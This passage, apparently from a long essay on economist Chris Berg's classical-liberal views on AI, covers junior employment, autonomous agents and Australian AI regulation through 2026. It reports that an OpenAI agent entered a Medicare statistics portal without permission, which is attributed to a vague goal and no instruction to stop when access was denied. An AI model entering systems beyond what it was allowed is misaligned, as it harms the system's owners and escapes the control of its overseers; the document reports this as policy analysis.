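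If AI is responsible for even part of the gap, "tasks not jobs" is less reassuring than it sounds. A junior job may consist largely of tasks that AI does well, such as first drafts and routine queries. An employer can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone, but a 23-year-old then can't find a first job. Ending junior hiring would also threaten the supply of people who can recognise a correct answer, because many of them learned to do so in junior jobs.

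Berg's 2025 prediction about professionals only partly fits this evidence. Exposed occupations include many office jobs, but one of SIEPR's two examples of the pattern is customer service, which seldom requires an advanced education. In the American data, age and experience seem to matter at least as much as schooling.

### When the model works alone

The submission's argument that people will remain necessary fit the chatbots of 2023, when someone typed a prompt, read the answer and typed another. Berg knew that this might change, since his June article had mentioned AutoGPT, an early program that could act on a user's behalf. By late 2026, AI agents often work without a human prompt at each step to finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the premise that a person must guide every stage no longer holds for that kind of work.

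People still choose the task, set its limits and answer for the result, which shows that some people are needed but not how many. If a programming task that used to take an eight-hour day now takes half an hour to describe to an agent and an hour to check, one programmer can complete about five such tasks a day. Employment then stays the same only if customers want about five times as much software. If they want twice as much, the work takes about 60 per cent fewer hours than before.

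The hour of checking may be the least reliable number in that example. Programmers can run automatic tests on software, but there is no such test for a business recommendation, and the consultants in the brand case missed errors in a task they had worked on themselves. Someone who sees only the finished product of an agent's day may do worse. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* found that quality improved by 0.27 points on agentic tasks and 0.82 on others, on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant and the models are now at least a year old.

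Employers expect to need less labour. The Reserve Bank of Australia surveyed more than 100 medium-sized and large firms for *Technology Investment and AI* (2025), and they expected their technology investments, particularly in AI, to save labour as well as raise productivity over the long term. The French firms that Genre and Parpais describe expected a moderately negative effect on employment within three years.

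## Australian AI policy and Berg's position in 2025 and 2026

The Australian government proposed binding AI rules in 2024, dropped them in 2025, and in 2026 announced a different set with a regulator to enforce them. Web searches found no press article by Berg on any of these decisions. The best evidence of his position is the August 2025 livestream and the booksellers' descriptions of his 2026 book.

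| Date | What the federal government did | Nearest known statement by Berg |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Consulted on "safe and responsible AI" | December submission to the New South Wales parliament |
| 5 September 2024 | Proposed ten mandatory guardrails | None |
| August 2025 | Had not legislated | Livestream of 21 August |
| 2 December 2025 | Released a national plan without an AI law | None |
| July 2026 | Announced national standards for AI | Book, listed for publication on 15 July |
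| 10 November 2026 | Announced safety duties and a regulator | None |

### The mandatory guardrails

In 2023 the government asked the public and industry how it should regulate AI. According to its news release, carried by Scimex, the public wanted stronger regulation and businesses wanted clarity. On 5 September 2024 Ed Husic, the industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or use AI in high-risk settings. These organisations would have had to manage risks, test their systems, keep a human in control and let people challenge AI decisions that affected them.

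The government planned to define "high-risk" by a set of principles, according to *Mandatory Guardrails*, a background page on the consultation. Principles can cover uses nobody has thought of yet, but each company has to work out whether they apply to its product. The Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI*, a submission to the consultation, focused on this definition. The Commission also argued that regulation should "enable AI adoption, not stifle it".

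The Menzies Research Centre, a think tank linked to the Liberal Party, objected more bluntly in its *MRC Submission* (2024). It compared the government's approach to banning fast cars because drivers might speed, instead of making speeding illegal. But governments both punish speeding and require working brakes. The comparison also assumes a driver, which an AI agent that breaks into a website unprompted doesn't have.

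In RMIT University's *Will new AI Safety Standards actually keep us safe?*, Berg's colleagues again disagreed with one another. Kok-Leong Ong, a professor of business analytics, warned that making companies disclose their use of AI could disrupt credit-card applications that now work well. Lisa Given wanted the guardrails to be mandatory, and cited a survey in which a third of Australian businesses were using AI without telling their employees or customers.

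The guardrails never became law. The government confirmed in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 that it would not pursue a standalone AI statute, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *From Algorithm to Biology*. Existing regulators would deal with AI in their own fields. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, a new AI Safety Institute, with A$29.9 million, would test models and advise those regulators, but it would not enforce anything itself.

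The government already had evidence by then. The Centre for Future Work's *Government light touch regulation*, a critique of the plan, lists five consultations and inquiries since 2022 that dealt with AI regulation or AI at work. The plan left workplace rules to further reviews and inquiries.

### Waiting while Europe regulated

When Berg joined the livestream in August 2025, the guardrails were still formally a proposal, but the government was in no hurry to introduce them. According to Queensland Economy Watch, he welcomed this hands-off stance because it gave Australia a chance to benefit from AI sooner. Gene Tunny writes that regulation in Europe, by contrast, was "already slowing the rollout of new AI tools", but he gives no evidence for this.

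The contrast supports Berg only if companies released products later in Europe, the law caused the delays, and European firms ended up using less AI. There is some evidence for the first claim. In 2024 Apple withheld its new AI features from users in the European Union, and Meta postponed its AI assistant there. But Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which is a competition law, and Meta's dispute was with Ireland's data-protection regulator. The main duties for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, had not taken effect when Berg spoke. The delays are therefore little evidence of what the Australian guardrails would have done, since the guardrails were much more like the AI Act than competition law.

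Berg, who has published on European data-protection law, could fairly reply that a company faces all of these rules at once. It may also hold a product back because it expects a law to apply soon, which would be a regulatory burden even though the law was not yet in force.

The evidence on adoption complicates the claim that EU law holds back the use of AI. Despite that law, generative AI was much more common among the French firms in the Banque de France survey than broad use of AI was among the Australian firms that Andrew Leigh wrote about. These figures don't show that France is ahead, because they cover firms of different sizes and broad use is a stricter measure. A fair test would follow similar firms in Australia and Europe from before the law to after it. If, for example, use rose from 20 to 45 per cent in Australia and from 15 to 38 per cent in Europe, the gap would have grown from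 five points to seven. The law might explain the extra two points, but not the five that existed before it.

Europe has also been moving in Berg's direction. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) describes policymakers in the EU, the United States, Britain and Australia as giving more weight to productivity and less to harm. This shift gives Berg some support, since legislators seldom soften a rule they think is working, but industry lobbying could also explain it.

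Neither written summary of the livestream mentions one drawback of waiting to regulate. In a comparison of regulatory approaches, the University of Technology Sydney warns that a permissive policy may speed up adoption but can also create long-term uncertainty and provoke hasty regulation later. A company deciding in 2025 whether to build an AI system for Australian hospitals could not know which rules it would face in 2027, so clear rules might have suited it better than the prospect of light ones.

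### AI companions

The livestream also covered people's relationships with AI, which the 2023 submission did not discuss. Economics Explored credits Berg with remarks on "parasocial relationships", one-sided attachments to someone who doesn't return them, such as a television presenter. Chatbots make such attachments easier because they reply, remember and are available at any hour. The speakers also discussed loneliness and possible therapeutic uses, including support for people on the autism spectrum, but the written summaries do not show who made which point or whether Berg proposed a remedy.

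Emotional attachment to AI companions is a problem for the position Berg signed in 2023, which relied on users to be sceptical and check what a model told them. A lonely person who has come to depend on a companion is less able to do either, and the company that runs it may earn more from longer conversations. But a ban would take the companion away from people it helps. Classical liberals have usually accepted more protection for children than for adults, so Berg could support limits for children without giving up his general view. The Australian government has started with the risks that chatbots pose to children.

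### What the 2026 book adds

Berg's *Artificial Intelligence: A Classical Liberal Approach* covers more than productivity. According to Foyles, it also covers the future of work, open-source AI and interpretability (the attempt to understand how a model's internal calculations produce its answers).

One theme is that neural networks, the software structures behind language models, are "emergent orders". The phrase comes from a tradition associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who used market prices as an example of useful order that nobody designed. Engineers likewise don't write a language model's abilities line by line, but train the model and then find out what it can do. A liberal might conclude that a regulator cannot specify good AI in advance. The developer's own uncertainty before training also strengthens the case for testing a model before release.

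The book also discusses the calculation debate, the twentieth-century dispute over whether a central planner could run an economy without market prices. Hayek thought a planner could not, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and much of it is never written down. Powerful AI reopens the question, since a planner could now process far more information.

The most important addition for policy is polycentric governance, in which many bodies make overlapping rules. If a hospital buys a program that reads scans, for example, its insurer may demand proof of accuracy, the radiologists' professional body may set standards for using the program, a medical-device regulator may test it, and a court may award damages if it misses a tumour. If one body makes a bad rule, the others can compensate, and people can see which approach works. A single AI regulator, by contrast,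 could apply its mistake to every hospital in the country.

Foyles' description also mentions "contestability" and "due process". In ordinary legal use, these mean that people can challenge a decision and are entitled to reasons and a fair hearing. They would address a weakness in the 2023 submission, which left most judgements about bias to whoever was using the model. A job applicant rejected by an AI system, for example, would at least have somewhere to complain. But the abandoned guardrails would also have required a channel for complaints, so any disagreement between Berg and the government on this point was probably about who should impose that requirement, and when.

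As a classical liberal, Berg can more easily support rules for automated government decisions. After the July 2026 announcement, the Attorney-General's Department listed a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies among the government's AI safety priorities. The framework would restrain the state and protect individuals, which classical liberals have long wanted.

The chapter list at Schweitzer Online includes "Alignment as an Institutional Problem" and "Doomerism and the Institutions of Liberty". Alignment is the task of making AI systems do what people want, and "doomerism" is a dismissive name for the belief that AI will probably cause a catastrophe. Berg has now addressed the danger that the 2023 submission left out, though it is impossible to judge how well from the chapter titles alone.

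### The national standards and the new regulator

In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced Australian Standards for AI, which he promised would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". Most of the detail concerned data centres and copyright. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese explained that large new data centres would have to pay for their grid connections and put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. AI companies would not be able to train models on Australian books, music, art or news without the creators' control. A new Office of AI in his department would coordinate the design of the standards, and he aimed to bring legislation to parliament early in 2027.

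Albanese also rejected a pause and said the government did not aim to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia could then miss out on investment. Berg would have had little objection to this. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, contrasted these "softer standards" with hard regulation such as the guardrails. Stephen King of the Productivity Commission called the speech a landmark. King (2026) argued in *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions* that AI poses different problems at each stage, from data centres to training to use. For example, a rule about a data centre's electricity does not stop an AI agent from entering someone else's computer.

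In September OpenAI reported that one of its agents had entered a Medicare statistics portal in June. The government commissioned a rapid review, and on 10 November Albanese announced safety duties for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), these companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls during development and deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government. A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties.

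The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider reforms to the criminal law, including a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit this offence if a model it developed caused harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor but said a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious.

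Berg's objections apply less to the plan than they would to a general licence. The plan covers only frontier companies, which spares most start-ups, and the proposed offence punishes harm after the fact, much as the Menzies Research Centre wanted for speeding. The duty to report incidents could help polycentric governance, because insurers and courts cannot respond to a break-in they do not know about. In this case, even the government did not find out for about three months. Independent evaluation is closer to the precaution Berg opposes, especially if the regulator can delay a release until the evaluators finish.

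Berg has made no known comment on either announcement. He often takes part in parliamentary inquiries, so he may have contributed to the federal joint committee on AI, which held hearings in October.

### Berg's allies and opponents

Unions and the Greens want binding rules, and the Australian Council of Trade Unions welcomed the November plan in *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), had called for regulation and investment in research in February. In UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026), he warned that Australia was unprepared for the opportunities of AI as well as its harms. Walsh has also accused parliament of being too gentle with the industry. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the joint committee's deputy chair, Jonathon Duniam,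 demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied the harder questions he thought the committee should have asked American AI executives.

The best reason for binding rules is that a company usually learns of a dangerous incident first and may prefer to keep quiet about it, as the Medicare breach clearly shows. There is also a good argument for restraint, because laws about AI become outdated quickly. The guardrails proposed in 2024 focused on high-risk uses, but two years later the urgent problem was agents that broke into computers. Parliament might already be rewriting the guardrails if it had passed them.

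Like Berg, the Productivity Commission and the Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, favour restraint in regulating AI. The Commission's case rests on costs and benefits, so better evidence of harm could change its advice. Berg also values AI as a means of limiting state power. *Chris Berg on Australia’s Classical Liberal Tradition to Techno-Optimism* (Ozer, 2025) reports a conference talk in which he grouped AI with blockchains and cryptography as "technologies of freedom" that extend individual sovereignty and property rights. Ozer is sympathetic and mixes in his own views, but the theme fits Berg's earlier books. That view would give Berg grounds to resist regulation even if the productivity gains turned out to be small. He would also have to explain why AI won't strengthen governments, which can use it to watch people.

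One proposal from the other side resembles Berg's own work. Chetan Arora, a software engineering researcher at Monash University, thinks the November plan is only half finished. In The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), he argues that the Medicare breach was a failure of permissions, because the agent had a vague goal and no instruction to stop when a system denied it access. He wants every deployed agent to have a document setting out what it may do alone, what needs human approval and what it must never do. Berg, Davidson and Potts proposed much the same in 2023, with a model's permissions written into a smart contract. Arora would make the limits compulsory, whereas Berg and his co-authors left them to the users. The agent in the Medicare case belonged to OpenAI, and the people whose portal it entered had no say in its limits.
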